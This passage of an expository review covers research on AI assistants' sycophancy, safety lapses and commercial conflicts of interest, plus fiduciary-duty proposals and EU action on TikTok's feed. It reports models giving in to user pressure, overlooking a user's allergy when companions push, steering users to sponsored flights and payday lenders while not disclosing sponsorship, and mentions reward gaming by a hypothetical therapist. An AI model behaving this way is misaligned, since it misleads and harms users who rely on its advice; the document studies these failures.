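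An assistant also has more reason to ask first when its action is hard to undo, such as buying a non-refundable ticket or cancelling a meeting, than when it makes a suggestion the user can reject in a second. The BFF app should have asked before changing the diary, because a question takes a few seconds and a missed meeting could damage the user's career. Training on approval discourages such questions, since users of the production chatbot in *CharacterFlywheel* tended not to give a thumbs-up when it asked a question.

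### Keeping to a long-term goal under pressure

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) created GoalPref-Bench, a test of conflicts between present wishes and long-term goals. The language model GPT-4o wrote its 250 scenarios from short descriptions of conflicts in areas such as health and finance. In one, a person wants to keep to a budget but also wants reasons to buy something now. In another, a person wants extreme workouts, although building up gradually would better protect them from injury.

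The model Qwen3 235B played both the assistant and the user. The assistant's instructions contained the relevant facts, along with explanations of why honest advice would help and why agreement would please the user and benefit the company. The user's instructions were to resist any advice that required effort and to ask for shortcuts. After each of ten rounds, another model judged whether the assistant had moved from supporting the goal to supporting the wish.

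The odds that the assistant had given in rose by about 42% with each round. In a second condition, the assistant also received a random profile of the user's age, work, personality and other traits, which made no clear difference. In a third condition, the user also argued from personal experience, and the odds of giving in were about 4.6 times as high as with generic objections. For example, if generic objections had succeeded in 20% of replies, personal ones would have succeeded in about 54%.

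This result is hard to interpret because personal experience can be a good reason to change advice. Someone who says that strict budgets have always led them to give up and overspend has given the assistant useful information. The judge was instructed to count easier alternatives as giving in if they undermined the goal, and the scenarios were written on the assumption that the long-term goal should take priority. The test measures how well an assistant sticks to a goal, so an assistant with a perfect score might also hold the would-be student to a savings plan they had sensibly abandoned.

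Kelley and Riedl ran their other tests on nine models, comparing replies written with and without a random user profile. A result of 50% would mean the profile made no difference. On 250 requests for personal advice, replies written with a profile were more emotionally validating in 66% of comparisons and more tentative in 70%, but more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27%. The profile apparently gave the models information they could use to question that view.

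In debates, by contrast, the profile made the models more open to the user's position in 70% of comparisons. The profile also made replies warmer on 250 posts by people whom a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, but it did not change how much responsibility the models assigned to the writer. Personal information therefore softened the models' tone fairly consistently, but its effect on the substance of their advice depended on the situation.

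Random profiles give a model some personal details, but they don't show how it would behave if it knew a user well. An assistant that had helped someone for a year would also know why they had set their goals, and could use that knowledge to defend a goal or to excuse abandoning it.

### Remembering an allergy when other people want something else

*CURATE* (Alberts, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether assistants protect a user's safety when it conflicts with what a companion wants. In the first message, the user mentions a severe allergy, a severe phobia, a physical limitation or a trauma, along with three harmless personal facts. After some trivia questions, the user asks very enthusiastically about an activity that would be dangerous or distressing for them. To pass, the assistant only has to mention the problem and take it into account.

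The researchers tested ten models on 337 cases, each in five versions. With no companion, the models passed 75% of the time on average. The pass rate fell to about 53% when one companion loved the dangerous activity, 47% with two such companions, and 43% with three. Three companions with unrelated wishes lowered the pass rate much less, so a longer conversation can't explain most of the decline.

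Alberts and colleagues conclude that the models favoured the desires of the many over the safety of one person. A weighted sum could produce this error. If the user's safety counts for 5 points and each companion's wish for 2, safety outweighs the wishes of two companions but not three. Requiring a minimum level of safety would give the same answer however many companions there are. However, most of the decline came with the first companion, which suggests that the models were not simply counting people. They may have stopped considering the allergy as soon as there was a reason in the conversation to say yes.

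The effect of instructions also suggests a failure of attention, since the models could use the information when directed to it. In the version with two companions, six models passed 48% of the time. An instruction to be helpful and harmless raised this only to 52%, but asking the assistant to consider the user's personal risks, sensitivities and constraints raised it to 95%.

The results differed between models when the companion had the safety problem and the user had the wish. Llama 3.1 405B's pass rate fell from 85% to 65%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from 1% to 42%. An assistant that serves only its user could recommend a meal that puts the user's partner in hospital, which the user presumably doesn't want.

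Llama 3.1 405B had the best average score, at 88%, but it also judged all the answers, so its result deserves some caution. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so their pass rates are weak evidence about current assistants. The results still suggest that an assistant could usefully keep serious risks in a separate list and check every recommendation against it, instead of relying on the model to recall a remark from earlier in the conversation.

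### Wanting an answer or wanting to work it out

A user who asks whether to leave a job may want a decision now but also want to get better at making decisions. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied this conflict in *LLMs as Oracles*. They say people use a model as an "oracle" when they ask it for an interpretation, a judgement, a decision or the words to send somebody. "Should I quit?" is an oracle question, unlike "What should I consider before quitting?"

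The researchers trained four small open models to give less directive answers. They then recruited 198 people, who each compared ten pairs of answers from before and after this training. Half the participants, chosen at random, picked the answer they preferred, which was the less directive one 46% of the time. The others picked the answer they would prefer if they wanted to reason about the situation themselves, which was the less directive one 53% of the time.

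The difference is small, and the reported p-values (0.006 and 0.048) probably overstate its certainty, since they are consistent with a test that treated all ten of a person's choices as independent. The second question also nearly described the less directive answer. The study shows that people's preferences depend on what they are trying to do, but it didn't follow participants to see which answers served them better.

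Ordinary training would still favour more directive answers, since an automated reward model gave lower scores to the models that had become least directive. When Cheng and colleagues had models predict what each user wanted before answering, three commercial models predicted "a fast answer" about half the time, compared with 8% or less for the open models. Telling a model that the user wanted to work things out for themselves made its answers less directive. Asking it to infer the user's three most likely long-term goals had no such effect, so a general instruction to think about the user's future is not enough.

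People may also misjudge what they ask for. In another part of the study, 52 people donated their chat histories, containing about 141,000 messages. Only 12 correctly named the way they most often used an assistant for personal matters. Having an assistant decide what to do ranked fourth in their reports but first in their chat histories. After seeing an analysis of their use, 23 said they used AI more than they wanted to and 25 said they used it about the right amount.

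When asked how an assistant should answer personal questions, 24 people wanted an equal balance between giving direction and helping them reach their own conclusions. Another 22 leaned towards help, and only 6 towards direction. The analysis they had just seen may have influenced their answers.

### What developers tell their models

Developers have to decide how far a model should look beyond what a user asks for. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training and treats as the final authority on Claude's character, the company wants helpfulness to reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions" rather than "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". But it also wants Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them.

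Claude's care for a user's deep interests and its respect for the user's judgement limit each other. If someone is buying a concert ticket, Claude has a reason to mention their early meeting and a reason to help them buy the ticket anyway. Anthropic prefers to develop the model's judgement instead of writing a rule for every case. It says that a model that followed a rule to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't help, might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person.

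OpenAI publishes its rules for models in a document called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI says this is because it respects human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

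The models can still question what a user asks for. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI says they should help users "make their own best decisions". They should try to understand the user's goals, clarify assumptions and give critical feedback where appropriate, but should not steer people with an agenda of their own.

Under both companies' principles, the assistant in the concert example would probably mention the early start briefly and then help with the ticket. The companies differ more in how they justify going beyond a request. Anthropic relies on the model's judgement of what care for the user requires, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on who has given which instruction. Judgement can adapt to unforeseen cases, but Anthropic acknowledges that it is less predictable and harder to evaluate. A chain of command is more predictable, but it sometimes ranks developers' instructions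 above users' wishes, and in those cases legal duties of loyalty to the user could matter.

Both companies describe what they want their models to do, which isn't evidence of what the models do. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and its study of personal guidance found some sycophancy.

### An optional mode for well-being

Anderson and colleagues argue that instructions and interface design can't fully correct a model whose training rewards immediate approval. They want providers to offer at least one widely available mode, trained with a different objective, that users could choose for personal advice. The ordinary assistant would remain the default for tasks such as coding and summarising, where people can judge success immediately.

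A user would choose one of three roles. A *concierge* carries out the request, so it would buy the concert ticket. A *collaborator* thinks the decision through with the user and might compare the costs of the concert and the dinner. A *coach* challenges the user when it matters and might ask whether the savings target is still important to them. The coach would have to explain its objection briefly, using the user's goals or the evidence. The user could overrule it, change the goal or switch roles at any time.

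The proposed mode would also look for patterns across a conversation or several weeks. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking about mixed signals from a romantic interest. It is reasonable to tell them once that the other person is probably busy, but repeating this for weeks may delay an honest look at the relationship. A rater who saw any one of these replies would still approve of it. The assistant could point out the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different kind of help.

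Training such a mode requires a measure of how things turned out. The easiest measures in the proposal score single replies for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. These features are proxies, so a model could learn to ask about other people's perspectives whether or not it helped. The hardest measure to apply compares whole conversations by their results, such as whether users later regretted what they did. An option of intermediate difficulty is to train a model to predict the eventual result from the conversation so far.

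*Potential-based shaping* can make such predictions safer to use. At each turn, the assistant receives the change in the predicted result as a reward, and at the end it also receives a reward for the real result. If the prediction rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and then falls back to 0.4, the two changes cancel out. The assistant therefore can't collect reward by repeatedly creating and undoing progress, unlike Marklund and colleagues' imaginary therapist, which got more reward by prompting the same small success forever. But Anderson and colleagues point out that shaping can't help if developers measure the wrong final result.

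It is also uncertain whether a coach would make people more independent. *LLMs as Oracles* includes an analysis of a three-week experiment in which 1,015 people used a chatbot that flattered them, contradicted them or did neither. Oracle questions made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering version, 5.5% to the contradicting version and 4.4% to the version that did neither. People who used the contradicting version increasingly asked it to judge whether things were right or appropriate. The proposed coach would push back only when it mattered, unlike that chatbot, which was told to push back, but the result is still a reason to test coaches for dependence as well as flattery.

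### Whether the mode would be paternalistic

An assistant is *paternalistic* if it overrides or steers a person's choices for their own good. The BFF app is a clear case. Anderson and colleagues' coach is much less paternalistic because, as with a personal trainer, the user asks for it, knows what it is for and can refuse its advice.

The ordinary assistant also favours some of the user's goals over others. A provider that trains it on immediate approval has already chosen to optimise for the user's next few minutes and ignore the next few months. Asking users to choose between clearly described modes would give them more control than they have now.

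The definition of well-being would still be somewhat paternalistic. If the provider scores the mode partly on users' satisfaction with life, the coach may learn to discourage a musician from leaving a secure job, even if the musician would accept years of worry for the chance to perform. Scoring the mode on the user's stated goals avoids this, but gives the coach less reason to object when a goal is harmful, such as an extreme diet. A provider could score the mode mainly on the user's goals and add a few minimum standards for protecting health and preventing harm to others. It would then have to publish and defend only those minimum standards.

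Letting people override the coach also has a drawback, because they are most likely to switch it off at midnight, when they most want reassurance or an expensive coat. But without an override, the assistant would be imposing a plan on someone who may have changed their mind for good reasons. A provider could borrow the delayed override from the 2020 phone experiment and let users choose in advance to make switching from coach to concierge take ten minutes.

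If the mode is optional, many of the people it could help may not turn it on, since the donated chat histories suggest that people often don't know how they use an assistant. A provider could ask everyone to choose a role when they first request personal advice, with none preselected. Even then, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, the labels and layout can steer people's choices, and "coach" is a more flattering word than "critic".

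### Finding out how the advice turned out

Anderson and colleagues suggest asking volunteers about their lives days or weeks after a conversation. Researchers could use established life satisfaction questionnaires, along with questions about the particular decision. They would first use the answers to evaluate the mode, and would use them in training only after showing that the answers measured something useful.

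Critics can object that such answers are sparse, noisy and intrusive. Anderson and colleagues reply that providers already optimise for engagement and retention, which also affect people's lives, and that nobody audits those effects. This is a good argument for collecting the answers, but a weaker one for training on them, because a model can exploit a noisy measure of well-being just as it can exploit thumbs-up ratings.

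Mitchell and colleagues note that people drop out of long studies, that those who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse, and that people may talk to a chatbot differently when they know researchers are recording them. Software could estimate someone's state of mind from their messages instead of sending questionnaires, but the researchers consider such estimates only weak approximations that depend on the context. Reading people's private messages for signs of distress also raises privacy concerns.

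Letting users choose their assistant also makes it harder to tell whether the assistant helps them. If 70% of people who pick the coach meet their savings targets and only 50% of concierge users do, the coach may have helped, or it may have attracted people who were already determined to save. A provider could test these explanations by randomly giving half of a group of volunteers the coach now and the other half in three months. That would show whether the coach works for people who want one, but not whether it works for anyone else.

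By the standard calculation, the trial would need about 31,500 people in each group to detect an improvement of 0.05 standard deviations in well-being if one in five answered after three months. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run a trial this large, but most university researchers could not. A coach might well have a larger effect on a specific decision than on well-being in general, so measuring both would be sensible.

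Training an assistant only to reduce regret lets users decide what counts as a bad result, but it rewards the assistant for changing what people want as well as for giving good advice. Researchers could record each person's goals at the start and later judge the results against both those goals and the person's current ones. If the two judgements differed widely for many users, someone would need to read the conversations to find out why. A person who has stopped saving and doesn't regret it may have found a better use for the money, or the assistant may have spent three months telling them not to worry about saving.

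## Assistants that recommend a sponsor's product

An assistant can understand its user's goals and still give bad advice if its provider earns more from a worse recommendation. Suppose a travel site earns a 10% commission on a $1,200 flight and no commission on a comparable $600 flight. If its assistant persuades the traveller to book the expensive one, the site earns $120 and the traveller spends $600 more.

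In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 language models handle this conflict of interest. Each model played a travel site's booking assistant. The system prompt named the site's airline sponsors and encouraged but did not require the model to favour them. The model then recommended either a sponsored flight or a comparable one at about half the price. The researchers chose the sponsors at random for each trial so that a model's bias towards a particular airline would not affect the results.

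Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 70% for Qwen 3 Next, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

Details in the user's message, such as an occupation, suggested whether the user was well off. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to well-off users 64.1% of the time and to poorer users 48.6% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro recommended it to 74% of well-off users. Its rate for poorer users was much lower, though the paper gives it as 0% in one place and 27% in another. Claude 4.5 Opus treated the two groups almost alike. The sponsored flight cost $600 more and offered no benefit in return, even to the well-off users who could more easily afford it.

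To separate the influence of the user's costs from that of the site's earnings, Wu and colleagues told the models both the user's wealth and the commission rate. They then fitted this equation:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper fare − sponsored fare) / wealth + γ × commission

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so zero means 50%. α is the baseline tendency, and β and γ measure how strongly the model responds to the user's loss and the site's gain. A $600 difference in fares is 60% of a user's wealth if they have $1,000, but 0.3% if they have $200,000. Most models responded to the user's loss, but fewer responded consistently to the commission. They seem to have followed the hint to favour sponsors unless the user was obviously short of money, rather than weighing how much the site would earn.

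It is debatable whether this makes the models disloyal. A human travel agent might also push a partner airline when the manager suggests it, and OpenAI's rules sometimes rank developers' instructions above users' wishes. The experiment measures how readily a model follows a weak commercial hint, so the company that writes the hint shares the responsibility. But telling models to act only in the customer's interest did not always help. Many then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time.

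### What the assistants left out

In a second experiment, the user asked to book a specific unsponsored flight. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 88% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. The researchers found no false statements about fares, journey times or stops, but when models brought up a sponsored flight, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average.

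| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight (first experiment) | Did not disclose the sponsorship (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Claude 4.5 Opus recommended sponsored flights least often of these five models, but it was also the least likely to say that a flight was sponsored. It almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user had asked for, whereas Grok 4.1 Fast did so about 95% of the time. Claude's failure to disclose sponsorships therefore probably influenced fewer choices, but users still could not tell why it had mentioned a flight they hadn't asked about.

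In another test, users asked for help with a maths problem. Every model solved it, but Claude 4.5 Opus also mentioned a sponsored study service in 25% of its replies, while GPT-5.1 never did. In a separate test, someone in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term, high-cost loans. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended them in at most 1% of replies, and every other model in this test did so in at least 60%. The system prompt told the models to promote the lenders only when necessary for the user's benefit, so they could have left the lenders out without disobeying it.

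### Asking for the cheapest flight

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on ten open models, whose weights anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open models chose the sponsored flight in 46.9% of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in 53.0% of 200. Rates for individual models ranged from 17% to 81%. All ten open models chose the sponsored flight more often for users who seemed better off.

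The researchers then added a short request to the user's message.

| Request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as an independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

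The last request worked best, but it asked for the cheapest acceptable flight as well as a table. Asking for the cheapest flight without a table worked nearly as well, so the experiment can't show how much a table would help by itself. A traveller who also cares about legroom or a short stopover would need to state those preferences.

The models in this test had details of both flights. If a site gave its assistant only the sponsors' flights, even an accurate table would omit the cheaper flight. Users also have to suspect a problem before they think to ask for a comparison. Maier and colleagues recommend teaching people to request comparisons, which would cost far less than retraining every assistant. They also expect price-comparison services to limit how much sponsors can overcharge.

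Neither measure would help someone who needs money today very much. In the payday-loan test, Maier and colleagues counted promotions in 958 of 1,000 replies from the open models and in all 200 from the OpenAI models. They counted any reply containing phrases such as "payday loan" as a promotion, so they could have included warnings against such loans. They checked 30 random replies and estimated that these mistakes inflated the count by less than 2%. A sample of 30 is too small to establish this, because even if it contained no mistakes, the true error rate could be nearly 10%. Even at that rate, more than 850 of the open models' 1,000 replies would be promotions.

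### How the scoring affects the results

In most of these tests another language model, called the judge, classifies the replies. Maier and colleagues made three mistakes when they first rebuilt the test from the description in the original paper, which did not specify the necessary details:

- They gave a judge too little room to answer. It used up its allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no verdict, so the rate of sponsored recommendations appeared to be 4.7% instead of about 65%.
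- Some models delivered their answers in a different data field, so the software stored blank replies.
- The judge read the models' private reasoning along with their replies. The reasoning repeated the word "sponsoring" from the instructions, which the judge mistook for disclosure to the user. The measured rate of concealment was 3%, while the original paper had found about 96% for a comparable model.

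The results still depended on the judge after they corrected these faults. Three judges scored the same 1,000 replies from the open models and found sponsored recommendations in 47%, 65% and 71% of them. The headline figure of 46.9% comes from the strictest judge. All three judges found that asking for a table reduced the rate to between 1.0% and 1.9%. Comparisons between conditions are therefore more dependable than the rate in any one condition.

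The replication also seems to compare figures in different units when it reports a close match for GPT-3.5's baseline tendency α, at 0.81 compared with 0.86 in the original. The replication's 0.81 is in log-odds, equivalent to a probability of 69%. The original baselines appear to be probabilities, because they all lie between 0 and 1 and include a 0 for a version of Claude that rarely chose sponsors. If so, the two results are 17 percentage points apart. The replication's other results still support the original finding that many models follow a hint to favour sponsors.

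### Advertising in ChatGPT

These experiments put the sponsorship into the model's instructions. ChatGPT began showing ads on 9 February 2026, but according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the ads are labelled "sponsored", appear visually separate from the answer and do not influence it. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found no publicly documented product that discloses an open auction for placing sponsored content in the text of an answer. The experiments are therefore evidence of what models might do if a company told them to favour sponsors, and their rates are not estimates for ChatGPT.

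OpenAI first showed ads to logged-in adults in the United States who used the Free plan or the cheap Go plan. Its more expensive plans have no ads, and Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day. OpenAI matches ads to the current conversation, past chats and earlier responses to ads. It says advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks, and that it keeps ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. It also shows no ads to users if they say they are under 18 or it predicts that they are.

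By August, ads had reached the United Kingdom, Brazil, Japan and several other countries. At the end of that month, OpenAI reported that they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026). In October, OpenAI said that 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026).

In February, OpenAI said it would show the most relevant ad first. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model now interprets what the user wants from several messages and that OpenAI auctions the ad space. Payment can therefore influence which ad appears without affecting the answer above it.

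In September, OpenAI began testing a format that is closer to the experiments. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes "Sponsored Agents", which let people who click on an ad talk to an agent sponsored by the business. These people chose to click on an ad, so they have more warning than the travellers in the experiments. But they may then ask the agent what to buy, and its sponsor has a direct interest in the answer.

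Sponsored content can also come from the external tools an assistant calls. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies advertising in such tools. A provider's promise about its own ads may not cover what its assistant retrieves from them.

Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads and of advertisers' influence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also ruled out letting businesses pay for a higher ranking. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users* reports that he said in 2025 that this would be "catastrophic".

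### What outsiders have been able to check

Outsiders can count ChatGPT's ads and record who sees them. Robinson (2026), in *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, reviewed more than 400,000 responses for Evertune, a marketing company, and found ads in about 13%. Emma Lurie and colleagues simulated 91 accounts representing different kinds of people. According to Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads.

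These findings don't show whether advertising affects the answers. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not reduced users' trust, but this isn't good evidence that the ads don't influence the answers, because users may not notice a bias. People in Cheng and colleagues' study apparently did not notice flattery.

A researcher could put the same shopping questions to accounts with and without ads and compare how often the answers recommend advertisers' products. Detecting a rise from 50% to 52% would take about 9,800 answers from each group, by the standard calculation. Ordinary tests of ability would be a poor substitute, since *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing models to serve ads lowered their scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2%.

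Comparing accounts with and without ads would miss a bias that affected both. If a company trained its model to encourage shopping in general, accounts without ads would receive the same biased answers. Ruling this out would require internal evidence of how the company made its training decisions.

### A duty of loyalty

Patients and legal clients face a similar problem, because they can't easily check an expert's advice. The law therefore gives doctors and lawyers a *fiduciary duty*, an obligation to act in the interests of the person who depends on them.

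In *AI loyalty* (2020), Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues proposed a comparable standard for assistants such as Siri and Alexa. A loyal assistant would put its user's interests first. Its designers would remove clear conflicts of interest, such as recommendations that earn them money, and prominently disclose any that remained. They would also reveal what the system optimises, so that users or auditors could compare it with the user's goals. Ideally, users could adjust the balance between considerations such as price, speed and privacy.

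The proposal also recommends learning users' values, where possible, from the preferences their choices reveal. This is a weakness because an assistant could end up serving impulses that its user wants to resist. Loyalty to one person can also harm others. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an assistant that delays a visiting dignitary's plane because its user has accidentally arranged two dinners for the same evening. Aguirre and colleagues reply that a loyal assistant should share its user's concern for other people and have some firm ethical limits.

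In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) writes that no fiduciary duty currently applies to chatbots, but argues that one should when a company designs a chatbot to act like a trusted adviser. Erickson answers the possible objection that a tool can't owe anyone loyalty by saying that the duty can fall on the companies that design and deploy the chatbot.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, sets out the duties such companies would owe their users. The duty of loyalty forbids them to put their own interests, or a third party's, ahead of the user's. They would also owe competent care, honest disclosure and good faith when they change the system. They could still make a profit, but not at the user's expense.

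In Lange's account, the duty arises when a company invites people to rely on it to act in their interests, even if its terms of service deny this. Long use, personal disclosures and a product built for advice or support all strengthen the case. The duty would cover a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months, but it might not cover a travel site's assistant that someone uses once, as in the flight experiments.

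### Why a conflict counts without harm

A trustee who invests a client's money in a business they personally profit from breaches the duty of loyalty even if the investment succeeds, because the fault lies in making the decision under a conflict of interest. Lange applies the same reasoning to assistants.

This can be reasonable even when the advice is good, because someone who receives a single recommendation can't tell whether the assistant would have given it without the payment. Even if a sponsored flight is the best one available, the traveller has reason to doubt it. A rule that required proof of harm would also require users to find evidence that usually only the company holds.

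Lange distinguishes this conflict from an honest mistake in choosing a proxy. Training on a signal that tracks what benefits users creates no conflict. User satisfaction is an imperfect proxy, so relying on it is at first a question of competence. It becomes a question of loyalty if the company knowingly leaves a fault in place because fixing it would reduce engagement. By this test, OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings in April 2025 looks like a failure of care, and keeping the flattering model to protect usage figures would have been a failure of loyalty.

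Tying measures of engagement to revenue creates an inherent conflict of interest. When about one ChatGPT response in eight carries an ad, a longer conversation gives OpenAI more chances to show one. Even if OpenAI keeps its promise about answers, it therefore has some reason to prolong conversations that the user would be better off ending.

### How an auditor could check for loyalty

Fiduciary doctrine requires a company to eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict by keeping it from affecting the company's judgement, and if that also fails, it must stop the activity. A plan without ads eliminates the advertising conflict for its subscribers. Keeping ads separate from answers can neutralise the conflict for everyone else, provided the staff who shape the answers are also independent of the advertising business.

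Lange proposes separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that make decisions affecting users. The company would identify who was accountable for each decision and record the reasons for it. Independent reviewers would then examine whether the company had trained and tested its assistant in users' interests.

Suppose a new version of an assistant gives slightly less useful shopping advice but increases clicks on ads by 3%. An auditor could investigate why the company approved it by checking whether the team responsible had seen the revenue figures and whether it had rejected a more useful version. The auditor could also test whether sponsorship affects the advice by changing which products have sponsors and seeing whether the recommendations change.

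A company could still keep selective records or choose friendly reviewers. For monitoring harm, Lange suggests using reviewers who have no commercial tie to the company and are free to publish what they find. Audits of loyalty would need the same independence.

The legal scholars Khan and Pozen have criticised broader proposals to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries. They argue that the conflicts are built into the platforms' businesses, and that the duty would be hard to enforce for so many users and might displace stronger measures. Lange responds by limiting the duty to extended relationships with assistants and presenting it as a supplement to regulation and competition policy. That response answers the last objection better than the others, because a company that depends on engagement would still have to police its main source of income.

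### Whether ads are a fair price for free access

OpenAI says ads pay for a faster and more capable free service. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* describes a consumer survey which suggests that most people would accept ads in return for free access, though they dislike ads that are hard to tell apart from information.

Ji and colleagues examined this trade-off with an economic model of a single company that chooses the quality, price and amount of advertising for each of its plans. Ad revenue can make it profitable to serve people who would otherwise get no useful service. Some of those people are better off as a result, but users who pay for plans with few or no ads can be worse off.

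Putting ads in a basic plan can let a company charge more for its ad-free premium plan. Suppose a subscriber values the premium plan at $30 a month and the basic plan, which costs $4, at $12. The basic plan would leave them $8 better off, so the company can charge at most $22 for premium before they switch. If ads reduce the basic plan's value to $7, it would leave them only $3 better off, and the company can charge up to $27 for the same premium plan.

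In some versions of the model, users as a group do best when a rule limits advertising without banning it. The limit keeps ads from spoiling the cheaper plans without removing the ad money that pays for them, as a ban would. The model assumes a monopoly, and competition could keep the premium price down.

This is a good argument for allowing some ads, but not for letting sponsors influence advice. If OpenAI has kept its promise, it reached its $1 billion rate with ads that didn't affect answers. Sponsored recommendations might earn more, but they would shift the cost of free access to the people who followed them. The traveller in the first example would pay $600 extra so that the site could receive $120.

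### Whether disclosure is enough

A company could instead let sponsors influence its assistant and tell users that they do. This would be better than most of the replies in the flight experiments, and it respects users' ability to discount biased advice. The company could also label sponsored recommendations itself, as OpenAI does for ads, rather than rely on the model to mention the sponsor.

Aguirre and colleagues doubt that disclosure would help much by itself. They expect companies either to bury it in terms nobody reads or to show it so often that people dismiss it, as they do privacy notices. Companies may also have a reason to keep it inconspicuous. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment in which labelling a product as advertising reduced trust in the AI, even though users had asked about that product. Some loss of trust may be appropriate, since the label is meant to help people judge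 how far to rely on the advice.

A traveller who learns from even a prominent label that an airline has paid for its place still has to find the cheaper flight. Disclosure works best when the alternatives are easy to compare, and worst when the user is desperate or the product is harmful. Erickson would let a chatbot disclose some conflicts of interest but would have it refuse to answer when a conflict could seriously harm the user. For the person in financial trouble, it would be better to drop the payday lender's sponsorship and answer the question, because a label would not make the loan cheaper and a refusal would leave them without advice.

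## Regulators and courts on feeds built for engagement

A duty of loyalty for assistants is still a proposal, but regulators and courts are already applying other laws to feeds. The European Commission, the European Union's executive, has made the most direct challenge to how a feed ranks what it shows. On 6 November 2026 it issued preliminary findings against TikTok's For You feed, an endless series of short videos chosen for each viewer. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful, especially to minors and vulnerable adults, when the videos concern subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image.

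*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. Officials argued that one such video may be harmless but that hundreds or thousands in a row damage people's mental well-being. Platform checks and surveys that cover one video at a time would miss this harm.

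### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Commission relies on two duties in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess how their recommenders contribute to *systemic risks*, including harm to minors, mental health and sleep. Article 35 requires them to reduce these risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

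The Commission argues that TikTok assessed the risks of its feed badly and did too little about them. The Act does not directly ban addictive design, as the engineering institution IET points out, and it does not make engagement an unlawful objective.

In its 2025 risk report, TikTok uses the term "Concentrated Content" for similar videos shown repeatedly, and accepts that watching them may harm well-being even if every video follows the rules. But Isola found that TikTok rated this risk only as part of a broad category that also covers long sessions and social comparison. TikTok rated the category's risk as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. The report gives little information about how often similar videos follow the first one, whether they become more extreme, or whether they keep people watching.

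TikTok's main safeguard is *dispersion*, or avoiding runs of similar videos on sensitive themes. To support its medium rating, the company cited its removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola objects that dispersion deals with videos TikTok allows, so removal figures can't show whether it works.

The risk report also doesn't state how much repetition TikTok allows. Even a strict limit might not be enough for a heavy user. If dispersion limited weight-loss videos to one in ten, someone who watched 400 videos in an evening would still see 40. Longer sessions therefore mean more repetition, and the Commission had already challenged the features that prolong them.

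### From addictive features to viewing time

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) set out its preliminary findings on TikTok's design in February. In July, the Commission issued separate preliminary findings on the protection of minors. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* describes what the Commission asked for in November. The table compares the February and November findings.

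| | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations | Repeated recommendation of similar videos |
| What TikTok failed to assess properly | Signs of compulsive use, such as minors' use at night and how often people open the app | How ranking by watching and liking can draw people into harmful repetition |
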